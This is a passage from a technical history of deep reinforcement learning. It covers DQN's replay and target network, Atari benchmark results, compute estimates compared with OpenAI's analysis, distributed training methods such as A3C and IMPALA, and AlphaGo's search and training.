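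Experience replay trains the network on random draws of 32 stored steps. Each draw mixes situations from many games and many earlier versions of the policy, so the training data depends little on what the agent is doing now. Replay also lets the network learn from each step more than once. If the program makes one update per step, as in the 2013 listing, it draws each stored step about 32 times on average before overwriting it.

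The stored steps come from older policies, so learning from them is off-policy. Mnih and colleagues say they chose Q-learning for this reason. TD-Gammon's method would not have been suitable because it learns from games played with the current policy. Replay removed one source of instability but introduced another, since off-policy learning is one of the conditions under which the convergence proofs fail.

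The target network is a frozen copy of the Q-network that keeps the target from moving with every update. When an update raises the value of one action, it often raises the values in the next state too, because the two screens look alike. If the target is calculated from those new values, it also rises, which leads to another increase. In the earlier one-weight example, w started at 10 with a target of 18, and each update pushed both up. With a frozen copy, the target stays at 18 while w climbs towards it and levels off.

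But after the next copy, the target in that example becomes 32.4, and w starts climbing again. A target network slows the feedback and gives other updates time to pull the estimates back down, but it does not guarantee convergence. When DeepMind researchers later ran many variants of the agent on Atari games, the estimates exceeded any possible return in 61% of the runs with ordinary Q-learning targets and in 14% of those with a target network.

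For the 2015 paper, DeepMind trained agents on five games with each device switched on or off. Each agent trained on 10 million frames, a fifth as many as in the main experiment, and DeepMind tried three learning rates for each combination. The scores below are the highest averages reached in periodic tests. Parr reproduces them from the slides of David Silver, one of DQN's developers.

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
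|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| *Enduro* | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| *River Raid* | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| *Seaquest* | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| *Space Invaders* | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay mattered more than the target network in four of the five games. In *Breakout*, replay alone raised the score eightyfold, while the target network alone raised it from 3 to 10. The exception was *Seaquest*, where the target network helped slightly more and the two together scored well above the sum of their separate results. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) single out replay as critical in *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's summary of the work.

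In the column without either device, a convolutional network trained by plain Q-learning scored 3 in *Breakout* and 276 in *Seaquest*, while the best linear learners in the original ALE experiments scored 5.2 and 665. The comparison is rough because the amounts of training and the test procedures differed, but a deep network alone was evidently not enough. DeepMind also tried the two devices with a single linear layer in place of the convolutional network, and the scores were far lower in all five games, so the devices were not enough on their own either.

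### Why DQN clipped its rewards

Atari games use very different scoring scales. A point in *Pong* changes the score by one, while a single event in another game can add hundreds. The error in the loss grows with the rewards, so a step size that suited *Pong* would cause very large weight changes in a high-scoring game. Choosing a new step size for each game would undermine the claim that one method learns them all.

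Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards only during training, changing every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 and leaving zeros alone. They reported the real game scores in the tests. Silver wrote in his slides for ICLR (2015), a machine learning conference, that clipping stops the Q-values from becoming too large. With the discount of 0.99 used in 2015 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the return cannot exceed 100 in any game.

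Clipping removes information about the size of a reward. In *Ms. Pac-Man* a dot is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but after clipping both are worth 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer a ghost to a dot. It learns to score as often and as soon as it can, which often but not always leads to a high score. Mnih and colleagues noted in 2013 that clipping might hurt the agent's performance because it could not distinguish rewards of different magnitude. Silver repeats the warning in his slides and then presents a variant, Normalized DQN, that trains on the true rewards.

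### Seven games in 2013

The 2013 experiments used the same architecture and learning settings for all seven games, except for a different frame skip in *Space Invaders*. Training lasted 10 million frames per game, though it is unclear from the paper whether that includes skipped frames.

Average scores jumped up and down during training, because a small change in the network's weights can send the agent into different parts of a game. This made progress hard to follow, so Mnih and colleagues also recorded the network's highest Q-value in each of a fixed set of states, which they had collected beforehand with a random policy. The average of these values rose smoothly, and none of the runs diverged. This suggested that training was stable, but rising predictions show that play is improving only if the predictions are accurate.

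The table gives average scores, except that the human score is the median. Sarsa is the best linear learner from the original ALE experiments.

| Game | Random play | Sarsa | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Rider* | 354 | 996 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| *Breakout* | 1.2 | 5.2 | 168 | 31 |
| *Enduro* | 0 | 129 | 470 | 368 |
| *Pong* | −20.4 | −19 | 20 | −3 |
| *Q\*bert* | 157 | 614 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
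| *Seaquest* | 110 | 665 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| *Space Invaders* | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

In all seven games, DQN beat the linear learners, including a stronger one that had learned which parts of the screen it controlled. The linear learners also had more help than DQN, from hand-made features. In many Atari games each kind of object has its own colour, so a separate feature for each colour comes close to marking where the objects are.

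The paper's claim that DQN beat earlier methods on six of the seven games comes from a comparison with HyperNEAT, which evolves a network for each game instead of training it by gradient descent. HyperNEAT scored 1,720 in *Space Invaders*, while DQN scored 1,075 in its best single game. HyperNEAT used a fixed sequence of play that always produces the same score, and Mnih and colleagues doubted that the sequence would still work after small random changes. DQN took one action in twenty at random during its tests, so it could not depend on an exact sequence.

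The human expert played each game for about two hours. DQN had the higher score in *Breakout*, *Enduro* and *Pong*, but the *Pong* result is weak evidence of expert-level play, because the human expert lost to the console's built-in opponent by three points. The *Beam Rider* score works out at 53% on the human-normalised scale, though Mnih and colleagues describe it as close to human performance. By the same calculation, DQN reached 11% in *Space Invaders*, 10% in *Q\*bert* and 6% in *Seaquest*. They attribute these weak results to the need for long-term strategies.

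### Forty-nine games and a professional tester

The 2015 agent trained on each of 49 games for 200 million frames, of which it saw 50 million and skipped the rest. In van Hasselt and colleagues' replication, this took about a week per game on one GPU. The architecture and settings were the same for every game. DeepMind had chosen the settings by an informal search on five games, *Pong*, *Breakout*, *Seaquest*, *Space Invaders* and *Beam Rider*, because a systematic search would have required too much computation. The other 44 games therefore tested whether the settings carried over to new games, much as the ALE's 50 held-out games had done.

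Kumaran and Hassabis report that DQN did better than earlier learning methods in 43 of the 49 games. Its human-normalised scores were highest in *Video Pinball* (2,539%), *Boxing* (1,707%) and *Breakout* (1,327%), and lowest in *Gravitar* (5%), *Private Eye* (2%) and *Montezuma's Revenge* (0%).

In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. After about 600 games of training, DQN had learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall and send the ball through it, so that the ball bounced around behind the wall and cleared bricks without returning to the paddle. Because clipping made every brick worth 1, the network's value for a position was an estimate of how many bricks it would still clear, with later bricks discounted. This estimate was about 17 while the agent was clearing the lowest bricks, and it passed 23 after the ball broke through. It had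 already risen to about 21 just before the breakthrough, which shows that the network predicted the tunnel's benefit.

A similar record from *Pong* shows how the agent chose between actions. When the ball was far away, every action had a value of around 0.7. As the ball approached and the paddle had to move up to meet it, the value of "up" stayed high while the value of "down" fell to −0.9, close to the −1 for losing the point.

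*Breakout* and *Pong* suit the agent because the consequences of an action arrive within seconds. With a discount of 0.99 per choice and 15 choices per second, a reward five seconds away counts for less than half as much as an immediate one. Kumaran and Hassabis call the tunnel surprisingly far-sighted, and it was for this agent, but a reward that is minutes away has almost no effect on its Q-values.

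The human scores came from one professional games tester, who used the same emulator, without sound, and could not pause the game or reload a saved position. The tester practised each game for about two hours, then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. DeepMind averaged the tester's scores over these episodes and the agent's over 30 episodes with varied starting conditions. "Human-level" in the paper meant at least 75% on the human-normalised scale, which DQN achieved in 29 games.

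This is a modest standard. Two hours is enough to learn a game's rules and basic tactics, but dedicated players practise for years, and the five-minute limit removes the advantage of surviving longer. The result also depends on who the tester is. DQN's 121% in *Space Invaders* came from a score of 1,976 against the tester's 1,652. Measured against the expert in the 2013 paper, who scored 3,690, the same agent would have reached about half the human level.

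The scale measures only the final score, so it also leaves out how an agent reached it. Kumaran and Hassabis point out that people already know how a ball bounces when they first play *Breakout*. Parr finds several things unsatisfying in the Atari results: the agent learns every new game from nothing, irrelevant graphics added to the screen can make it behave strangely, and there is some evidence that it partly memorises its solutions. These limits do not change the 2015 result that one program with one set of settings learned dozens of different games from the screen, but they do mean that "human-level" describes only scores under particular conditions.

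### From Double DQN to Rainbow

DQN's estimates were often too high because the Q-learning target uses the largest of several estimated values, which is likely to be one that errs upwards. Suppose every action in a state is really worth zero, and each estimate is off by a random amount between −1 and 1. The estimates are right on average, but the largest of four will average 0.6, and the largest of 18 will average 0.89. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that errors from any source can have this effect, as long as they differ between actions.

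They illustrate this overestimation with a small experiment that involves no randomness. They took ten equally good actions and fitted a curve to exact samples of each action's value, leaving out different samples for each. The highest of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. More flexible curves that passed through every sample did worse, because they strayed further between samples. So a bigger network will not necessarily cure the problem.

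Overestimation is harmful because, in practice, it is uneven. If it raised all values equally, the best action would still have the highest estimate. Q-learning also builds estimates from other estimates, so the errors spread to earlier states. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, DQN's scores fell during training as its value estimates rose sharply.

Double DQN separates choosing the next action from valuing it:

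y = r + γ · Q(s′, a*; θ⁻), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a′; θ)

In Double DQN, the current network picks the action and the older copy estimates its value. If the current network overrates an action by chance, the copy may not overrate it too. The two are not fully independent, because the copy is an earlier version of the same network. DQN already keeps this copy, so the change requires almost nothing extra. In a later comparison on 57 games, Double DQN raised the median human-normalised score from 79% to 117%.

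Prioritised replay changes which stored steps the agent learns from. The 2013 paper had noted that uniform sampling is as likely to pick a routine step as an instructive one. Prioritised replay picks a step more often if the network's last error on it was large. Silver's *Tutorial*, a set of slides on deep RL, describes this as weighting experience by surprise. In DeepMind's tests, DQN performed better with prioritised replay than with uniform replay in 41 of 49 games.

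*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), by Wang, Schaul and colleagues, changes the network instead of the learning rule. After the shared convolutional layers, the duelling network splits into two streams. One estimates V, the value of the state whatever the agent does, and the other estimates A, the advantage of each action over the rest. A final layer combines them:

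Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

In many situations the choice of action hardly matters. When the road ahead is empty in the racing game *Enduro*, for instance, steering left or right makes little difference. An ordinary Q-network has to learn the value of such a state separately for every action, but in a duelling network each step improves the shared estimate V. This raised the score in *Enduro* from 1,212 for a tuned Double DQN to 2,258, and in *Krull* from 7,921 to 11,452. In *Breakout*, the tuned Double DQN scored higher, with 419.

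The three changes can be combined because they affect different parts of the agent. Silver reports that an agent with all of them had three times the mean score of the 2015 DQN. But a mean over Atari games can depend heavily on a few very high scores, and the gains did not add up in every game. Adding prioritised replay to the duelling network raised its score from 2,258 to 2,306 in *Enduro* but lowered it to 10,374 in *Krull*.

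*Rainbow* (2017) describes an agent that combines these three changes with three more. One adds up the actual rewards from several steps before relying on an estimate. Another predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of their average. The last replaces ε-greedy choice with random noise in the network's weights, and the network learns how strong that noise should be. After 200 million frames, including skipped ones, Rainbow's median human-normalised score on the 57 games was 223%, compared with 79% for DQN. It passed DQN's final level after 7 million frames.

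The Rainbow team also removed each component in turn. Removing either prioritised replay or multi-step rewards sharply lowered the median score. Removing either the double or the duelling component changed it little, although each had been a clear improvement on its own. The team suggested that the double component had little effect because Rainbow's predictions cover only a limited range of returns, which already reduces the overestimates that Double DQN was designed to correct.

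## How much computation the first agents needed

DeepMind's 2013 agent needed about 200 times less computation than the network that had won the ImageNet competition the year before. This is surprising because the deep RL boom is often attributed, with some truth, to cheaper and faster hardware that let researchers run old ideas.

### OpenAI's two methods

In 2018 OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, an analysis of how much computation researchers had used to train well-known AI systems. It measures computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications) a second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

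The more accurate of its two methods counts the operations directly:

operations = multiply-adds per forward pass × 2 × 3 × training examples processed

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The factor of 2 is there because each multiply-add counts as two operations. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass and the backward pass, which calculates how to change each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

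When a paper lacked the details needed to count operations directly, OpenAI estimated the computation from the number of GPUs, their rated speed and the days of training, assuming that the GPUs had run at a third of their rated speed. It aimed for estimates that were correct within a factor of two or three.

The computation used to train the 2012 ImageNet network can be estimated by counting operations or from hardware running time, and the two results are close. Counting operations gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, based on 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs at 0.75 billion multiply-adds each. Hardware running time gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, based on two gaming cards, each rated at 1.58 trillion operations a second, running for five to six days.

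### The 2013 agent

For the 2013 deep Q-network (DQN), OpenAI counted 1.23 million multiply-adds in the first layer and 0.66 million in each of the next two, or about 2.5 million per pass. It assumed 5 million updates of 32 stored steps each:

2.5 million × 5 million × 32 × 2 × 3 ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ operations

OpenAI puts the computation used for DQN at 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ petaflop/s-days. The ImageNet network used about 215 times as much, 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. According to OpenAI, most of the results it studied from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs and between 0.001 and 0.1 petaflop/s-days. The bottom of that range is nearly 40 times the figure for DQN.

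Two of the inputs to OpenAI's calculation do not match the DQN paper. OpenAI has three images going into the network, but DQN stacks four, which raises the count by 16%. OpenAI also assumes 5 million updates, but the correct number is less certain. Mnih and colleagues report training on 10 million frames, and their program listing has one update after each action. That means 10 million updates if they counted only the frames the agent saw, or 2.5 million if they also counted skipped frames. With four images and this range of updates, the total is between 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ petaflop/s-days, so the ImageNet network used about 90 to 350 times as much computation.

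The count also leaves out the extra forward pass that computes the Q-learning targets for each stored step, which adds about a third, and the choice of actions, which adds only about 1%. It excludes the emulator, which ran on an ordinary processor, and any trial runs before the published ones, and nobody outside DeepMind knows how many there were. But the ImageNet figure also covers only a single successful run, and by OpenAI's count, all seven Atari games together used about a thirtieth as much computation as that run.

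### The 2015 agent

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) lists the layer sizes of the larger 2015 network, so the same method works for that network. In a convolutional layer, the number of multiply-adds is the number of positions times the number of filters times the number of weights in each filter.

| Layer | Calculation | Multiply-adds |
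|---|---|---|
| 32 filters of 8 × 8 over 4 images | 20 × 20 × 32 × 256 | 3.28 million |
| 64 filters of 4 × 4 over 32 maps | 9 × 9 × 64 × 512 | 2.65 million |
| 64 filters of 3 × 3 over 64 maps | 7 × 7 × 64 × 576 | 1.81 million |
| 512 fully connected units | 3,136 × 512 | 1.61 million |
| 18 outputs | 512 × 18 | 0.01 million |
| Total | | 9.35 million |

These layers contain about 1.7 million weights, slightly more than the 1.5 million van Hasselt and colleagues reported for the network, so the sizes are at least roughly right.

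The agent trained for 200 million frames, counting skipped ones, and made one choice every four frames, or 50 million choices in total. In DeepMind's published settings, it was updated once every four choices, which gives 12.5 million updates. Assuming an update after every choice would make the figure four times too high.

9.35 million × 12.5 million × 32 × 2 × 3 ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations

This is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ petaflop/s-days, about ten times OpenAI's figure for the 2013 agent and 1/22 of the figure for the ImageNet network. Adding the passes that compute targets and choose actions raises it to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. The full set of 49 games took two to three times as much computation as the ImageNet network.

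### Two hours of arithmetic, eight days of training

These totals suggest that a training run should have finished in half a day, even if the arithmetic and the game emulation never overlapped. DeepMind used Nvidia's K40 card, which OpenAI rates at 4.2 trillion operations a second. At that speed, the arithmetic for one game would take about two hours. The emulator can produce up to 6,000 frames a second, so 200 million frames would take a little over nine hours.

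Nair and colleagues report that training took 12 to 14 days per game on one GPU. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) gives 8 to 10 days on a K40 for DQN and its close variants. The real runs therefore took 17 to 30 times as long as the estimate, and the card used about 1% of its capacity for the calculations the method requires.

DQN gives a GPU very little to do at a time, and a GPU is fast only when it can do thousands of calculations at once. The ImageNet network needed 80 times as many multiply-adds to process a photograph as DQN needed to process a stack of Atari frames. At its rated speed, a K40 GPU would take about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic for an update on 32 stacks, and about five millionths of a second to do it for choosing one action. Copying the images to the card, starting the calculation for each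 layer and copying the result back can easily take longer than the arithmetic.

The other reason is that acting and learning alternated. The emulator has to wait for the network to choose an action, and then the network needs new frames from the emulator before it can choose the next one. The emulator also stops while the program updates the weights. In an eight-day run, each choice took 14 milliseconds on average, including its share of the updates, while emulating four frames takes less than one millisecond.

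Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, provide good evidence for this explanation. They reorganised DQN so that the processor and the GPU worked at the same time. This cut the time for a run of 200 million frames from 25 hours to 9 on the same graphics card, a single GTX 1080 made for gaming. Even the original 25 hours was far below eight days, although the GTX 1080's rated speed is only about twice that of the K40. Faster processors and better software had presumably removed much of the delay already.

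A high-end desktop PC can now train an Atari agent for 200 million frames within 12 hours, as Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) showed in *Beyond The Rainbow*. Their agent adds six improvements to Rainbow and is much better than DQN. Its average human-normalised score over the middle half of 60 games is 740%.

DQN's low use of the GPU matters for any comparison based on OpenAI's figures. OpenAI's second method assumes that a GPU achieves a third of its rated speed. Applied to eight days on a K40, it would give 0.011 petaflop/s-days for one game, which is 30 times the direct count and twice the figure for the ImageNet network. The two methods agree for ImageNet because training on photographs keeps a GPU busy. They give opposite answers about whether DQN used more computation than the ImageNet network, and a laboratory pays for the days that a GPU is occupied, whether or not it is busy.

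### What had to be available

Training DQN on one Atari game took 8 to 14 days on a single graphics card, which was ordinary for the period. The ImageNet network took the equivalent of 11 days on one card. Most university groups could buy a single card. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Machado and colleagues, 2015) reports that DQN ran at about 20 frames a second on a desktop processor, including skipped frames, a third of the speed at which a person plays. At that rate, 200 million frames take 116 days. The paper cites about 330 frames a second for DQN on a GPU, which reduces the time to one week.

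A rough calculation shows why nobody trained an agent like DQN in 2005. If processors doubled in speed every two years, one from ten years earlier would have been about 30 times slower, and learning a single game would have taken ten years. Cheaper computing therefore removed an obstacle, but DQN needed only a minimum level of computing power, not a record-breaking amount.

A GPU needed fast convolution code, which took specialist skill to write, and DeepMind reused the code from the ImageNet network. That code and the Arcade Learning Environment had appeared only the year before the first DQN. Mnih and colleagues reported that the 2013 agent made 50,000 updates in about half an hour. At that rate, OpenAI's 5 million updates would have taken about 50 hours. Researchers could have afforded an experiment of that length a few years earlier. The timing of the first DQN fits the arrival of the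 code and the Arcade Learning Environment better than it fits a fall in hardware prices.

DeepMind's main advantage was having many graphics cards. Showing that a method is general requires training on many games, and 49 games at 8 to 14 days each take between 390 and 690 card-days. That is one to two years of continuous running on one card, or up to two weeks on 49. Testing replay and the target network on five games, with four combinations and three learning rates, took another 60 runs, each a fifth of the full length. Together they add the equivalent of 12 full runs, not counting any search for good settings.

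Even DeepMind trained its DQN agent only once on each game, and Liang and colleagues object that a single run does not show how much the scores vary by chance. They wanted several DQN runs per game but considered the GPUs needed too expensive. They ran their own method 24 times on each game. Doing the same with DQN at 330 frames a second would have taken more than 22 years on one GPU.

DQN, the first successful method, needed a GPU to be practical, but A3C, described by Mnih and colleagues in 2016, did not. A3C learns from many copies of the game at once instead of from a replay memory. After four days on 16 ordinary processor cores, its median human-normalised score over 57 games was 117%, compared with 48% for DQN after eight days on a GPU. Replay takes a lot of computation. The 2015 DQN, for example, trained on 32 stored steps for every four it played.

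### The linear learner that came close

If a lack of computing power had held researchers back, older and simpler methods should have stayed far behind DQN. Liang and colleagues, at the University of Alberta and Franklin & Marshall College, tested this using linear learning with a fixed set of features. They asked which properties of DQN's network were responsible for its scores, then built those properties into the features by hand, one at a time.

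Researchers began with the *Basic* features of 2012, which record the colours present in each tile of the screen. DQN's network can respond to two nearby objects anywhere on the screen, so the researchers added features for the relative positions of colours, such as a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one. With the same 5,000 training episodes as the 2012 learners, this version beat all four of the earlier image-based feature sets in 41 of 53 games. It won at *Pong* by 20 to 15 on average.

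DQN can also detect movement because it receives several frames. The next version therefore compared the current screen with the one five frames earlier, and it scored higher than the version without movement in 40 of 49 games. The final version, called Blob-PROST, grouped neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs, a crude way of detecting objects. It has about 115 million possible features, but a screen contains only 6 to 412 blobs, so very few features are active at once.

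The table shows Blob-PROST's average scores over 24 runs of 200 million frames, alongside the scores of the best image-based linear learner of 2012 and the 2015 DQN.

| Game | Linear learner, 2012 | Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | −19.0 | 20.1 | 18.9 |
| *Enduro* | 129 | 257 | 302 |
| *Asterix* | 987 | 4,401 | 6,012 |
| *Q\*bert* | 614 | 6,947 | 10,596 |
| *Seaquest* | 665 | 1,664 | 5,286 |
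| *Breakout* | 5.2 | 46.7 | 401 |

These are among the nine games that Liang and colleagues used to choose their settings, and Blob-PROST did better on the rest. Over all 49 games, its middle run scored higher than DQN's single run in 21 and reached 75% of the human tester's score in 20, compared with 29 for DQN. The best of its 24 runs reached that level in 34 games, but comparing the best of 24 runs with a single run favors Blob-PROST. DQN also had an advantage, because DeepMind tested the agent every 4 million frames and reported the best version, even if its play later got worse. Liang and colleagues conclude that their method is competitive but probably slightly worse overall.

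A large part of DQN's lead over the 2012 learners therefore came from how it represented the screen and from longer training, neither of which depended on a deep network. Blob-PROST needed no GPU, but it still took a great deal of computing. It ran at 280 to 1,500 frames a second on one desktop processor, so a full run took between a day and a half and eight days, and there were more than a thousand runs.

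The result is also weaker evidence than it seems that someone could have matched DQN without a deep network, because the researchers found the right features by studying a network that had already learned to play. In principle somebody could have designed them in 2012, but the Alberta group had tried five feature sets by then and none came close. The features also rely on the flat, single-coloured shapes of Atari graphics, so they would be of little use for a camera image or a three-dimensional game. DQN's network had no built-in list of colours and offsets, which made it a better starting point for later work than its lead in the scores alone would suggest.

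### What the compute chart can show

The claim that computing power drives progress in AI usually rests on OpenAI's analysis. In its chart of selected results, computation grows about tenfold a year, ending with AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that used some 300,000 times as much computation as the ImageNet network. OpenAI later added older systems and found that computation had doubled about every two years until 2012 and every 3.4 months after that.

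Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, thought this reasoning was backwards. In comments collected by the news site Synced in the article *AI Doubling Its Compute Every 3.5 Months*, he said that technical people will use whatever machines they can get, and that the chart was only "showing the increasing availability of resources to DL researchers". On this view, the line would rise even if the extra computation achieved nothing.

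Howard is right that the chart cannot establish a cause. OpenAI chose well-known results that used a lot of computation for their time, so the line shows how much the largest projects used, but not what smaller ones could have achieved. OpenAI also lists important results that used little computation. One is the Adam optimiser, a method for adjusting a network's weights that became standard, which used less than 0.0007 petaflop/s-days.

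But DQN does not fit Howard's account very well either. Dave Gershgorn, then a reporter at Quartz, told Synced that the most interesting thing about the chart was how much of an outlier DQN remained. If researchers used all the computation they could get, a company with DeepMind's resources would not have produced a result so far below the line. DeepMind's program could not fully use even one GPU, and a faster card would have helped little until somebody changed how the agent acted and learned.

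DeepMind's test of DQN's components is the best evidence that the boom was not driven by hardware alone. The same network, trained on the same number of frames, barely learned *Breakout* without experience replay and a target network.

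## Training across many machines, from Atari to Dota 2

DQN needed 8 to 14 days to learn one Atari game, largely because its emulator sat idle while its network ran, and vice versa. Running many copies of the game at once removes most of that idle time. Copies of *Breakout* run independently, so a hundred computers can produce about a hundred times as much experience in an hour as one. Supervised learning has no direct equivalent, because adding computers does not produce more labelled photographs.

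Learning is harder to spread across machines because all the copies are supposed to improve the same network. The machines must exchange either recorded play or computed weight changes, and the network may have changed by the time these arrive. Much of the engineering between 2015 and 2019 dealt with that delay.

### A hundred copies of DQN

In 2015, Nair and colleagues at DeepMind built Gorila (General Reinforcement Learning Architecture), an early large system for training across many machines. It ran 100 copies of DQN in parallel. Each copy had an actor that played the game, its own replay memory, and a learner that drew stored steps from that memory and calculated a gradient, the direction and size of the change to make to each weight. The learners sent their gradients to a parameter server, a master copy of the weights divided among 31 machines, which applied the gradients as they came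 in. The actors and learners fetched the current weights before every step of play.

On a busy cluster, some machines slow down or drop out, so a gradient can be based on weights that the server replaced long ago. The server discarded any gradient older than a set limit. Learners also discarded gradients from steps with an unusually large loss.

After at most six days of training, Gorila scored higher than one-GPU DQN in 41 of 49 games. In 38 games it passed DQN's final score within 36 hours, which Nair and colleagues summarise as roughly ten times faster. The figure of 41 comes from a new test that started each game from one of 100 positions taken from a professional's play. Under DQN's original test, which began with a random period of doing nothing, Gorila won in 31 games. Part of its advantage therefore came from coping better with unfamiliar positions, perhaps because its 100 actors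 had seen more of each game.

Gorila used about 130 machines to get ten times the speed, which is inefficient. Six days of training took about 780 machine-days, compared with 12 to 14 days on a single GPU. A company with a data centre could accept that to get results within a week, but a university group usually could not.

### A3C and the policy gradient

Mnih and colleagues applied the same idea on a single computer in 2016. Their algorithm, A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), runs 16 threads on 16 processor cores. Each thread plays its own copy of the game and updates a shared set of weights without waiting for the others. The threads are in different parts of the game, so their updates are varied enough that A3C doesn't need experience replay. Without a replay memory, learning no longer has to be off-policy, so researchers could use deep networks with methods that adjust a policy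 directly.

A3C's network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability π(a | s) for each action, and the critic gives V(s), the return it expects from the present state. After every few steps, the thread calculates the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the critic had expected:

A = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s after k steps) − V(s)

Suppose the critic values the present screen at 2.5. The next three rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the critic values the screen that follows at 2. With a discount of 0.99, the advantage is 0.98 + 0.97 × 2 − 2.5 = 0.42. The policy-gradient update then moves the actor's weights:

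change in θ = step size × A × ∇ log π(a | s; θ)

The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the chosen action more likely. The update makes the agent choose that action more often in similar states if the advantage is positive, and less often if it is negative. In a good position every action may lead to a high return, so without subtracting V(s), the update would make whichever action the agent happened to try more likely. A3C also adds a small bonus for varied choices, to keep the agent from settling on one action too early.

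The scores below are human-normalised averages over 57 games, tested from human starting positions.

| Agent | Training | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 8 days, one GPU | 121.9% | 47.5% |
| Gorila | 4 days, 100 machines | 215.2% | 71.3% |
| DQN with prioritised replay | 8 days, one GPU | 463.6% | 127.6% |
| A3C | 1 day, 16 cores | 344.1% | 68.2% |
| A3C | 4 days, 16 cores | 496.8% | 116.6% |
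| A3C with a memory layer | 4 days, 16 cores | 623.0% | 112.6% |

A3C had the highest mean score, but its median was lower than that of DQN with prioritised replay, so the record came from very high scores in some games, not from better play in a typical game.

With 16 threads, A3C reached a given score 12.5 times as fast as with one. For plain Q-learning in the same framework the factor was 24, more than the number of threads, because the more varied experience also reduced the number of frames it needed. A3C also handled continuous actions, and it found good solutions to MuJoCo tasks within a day. In a car-racing simulator it reached roughly 75% to 90% of a human tester's score after about 12 hours.

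### IMPALA and stale experience

A3C's threads each do small calculations, which suit ordinary processors but leave a GPU mostly idle. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) instead had the actors play and send their recorded experience to a central learner, which makes all the weight changes on a GPU, in large batches. Each actor fetches the newest weights, plays a fixed number of steps, puts the record in a queue and starts again without waiting for the learner.

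As a result, the learner is often several updates ahead of the policy that produced the data. IMPALA corrects for this with a method called V-trace. The actor records the probability μ with which it chose each action, and the learner compares this with the probability π that the current policy gives the same action:

weight = min(1, π / μ)

If the actor chose an action with probability 0.5 and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.1, that step gets a fifth of its full weight. The ratio of the two probabilities can also be very large, which would make learning erratic, so V-trace caps it at 1. Espeholt and colleagues compared learning with and without the correction on five three-dimensional tasks. In one that involved finding goals in a maze, the average return was 229 with V-trace and 95 without the correction.

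IMPALA processed 250,000 frames a second, including skipped ones, with 500 processor cores and one GPU. A version with a small network finished 200 million Atari frames in under an hour. On a set of 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, IMPALA needed about 10 hours to reach the level that A3C approached after seven and a half days.

### Simulators that run on the GPU

IMPALA's fastest setup used hundreds of processor cores to supply a single GPU with data, so the next step was to move the simulator onto the GPU as well. This avoids the slow copying of observations between processor and GPU. In 2018 researchers at Nvidia trained a simulated humanoid to run in under 20 minutes with one GPU and one processor core. CuLE, an Atari emulator that Nvidia released in 2019, runs thousands of games at once on one GPU and produces up to 155 million frames an hour. Nvidia's Isaac Gym followed in 2021 for robot tasks,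 and its developers reported training 100 to 1,000 times faster than with simulators on ordinary processors.

Physics simulations run well on a GPU because every copy of a robot goes through the same equations in the same order. Copies of a game soon follow different branches of the program, which a GPU handles less well. Moving a large commercial game to a GPU would also mean rewriting its whole engine. The most expensive projects of the boom, on *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*, therefore ran their games on CPUs.

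### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In a two-player game, an agent can also train against copies of itself. The advantage of self-play, which TD-Gammon had used, is that the opponent improves along with the learner. This approach had not succeeded in Go until DeepMind's AlphaGo combined learned networks with search.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, first trained a policy network to predict strong human players' moves in about 30 million positions. It predicted 57% of the moves correctly. They then used policy-gradient learning to improve the network over 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself, which took a day on 50 GPUs. They trained a separate value network to predict the winner from positions in self-play games.

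During a match, AlphaGo simulates many continuations from the current position. At each point in a continuation, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average result of the move so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s, a) counts tries of the move, and c sets how much to explore. The search tries moves with a high P early, and a move's bonus shrinks as the search tries it more often. At the end of each continuation, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of a quick, rough play-out to the end of the game.

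The distributed version of AlphaGo, which ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. Both matches used the full 19 × 19 board and ordinary rules.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, used no human games. It has one network with two outputs, a set of move probabilities p and a predicted result v. Before each move in a self-play game, it runs 1,600 simulations. The share of simulations that went to each move, written π, is usually a better policy than p because the search has looked ahead. Training makes the network imitate the search and predict the eventual winner z:

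loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

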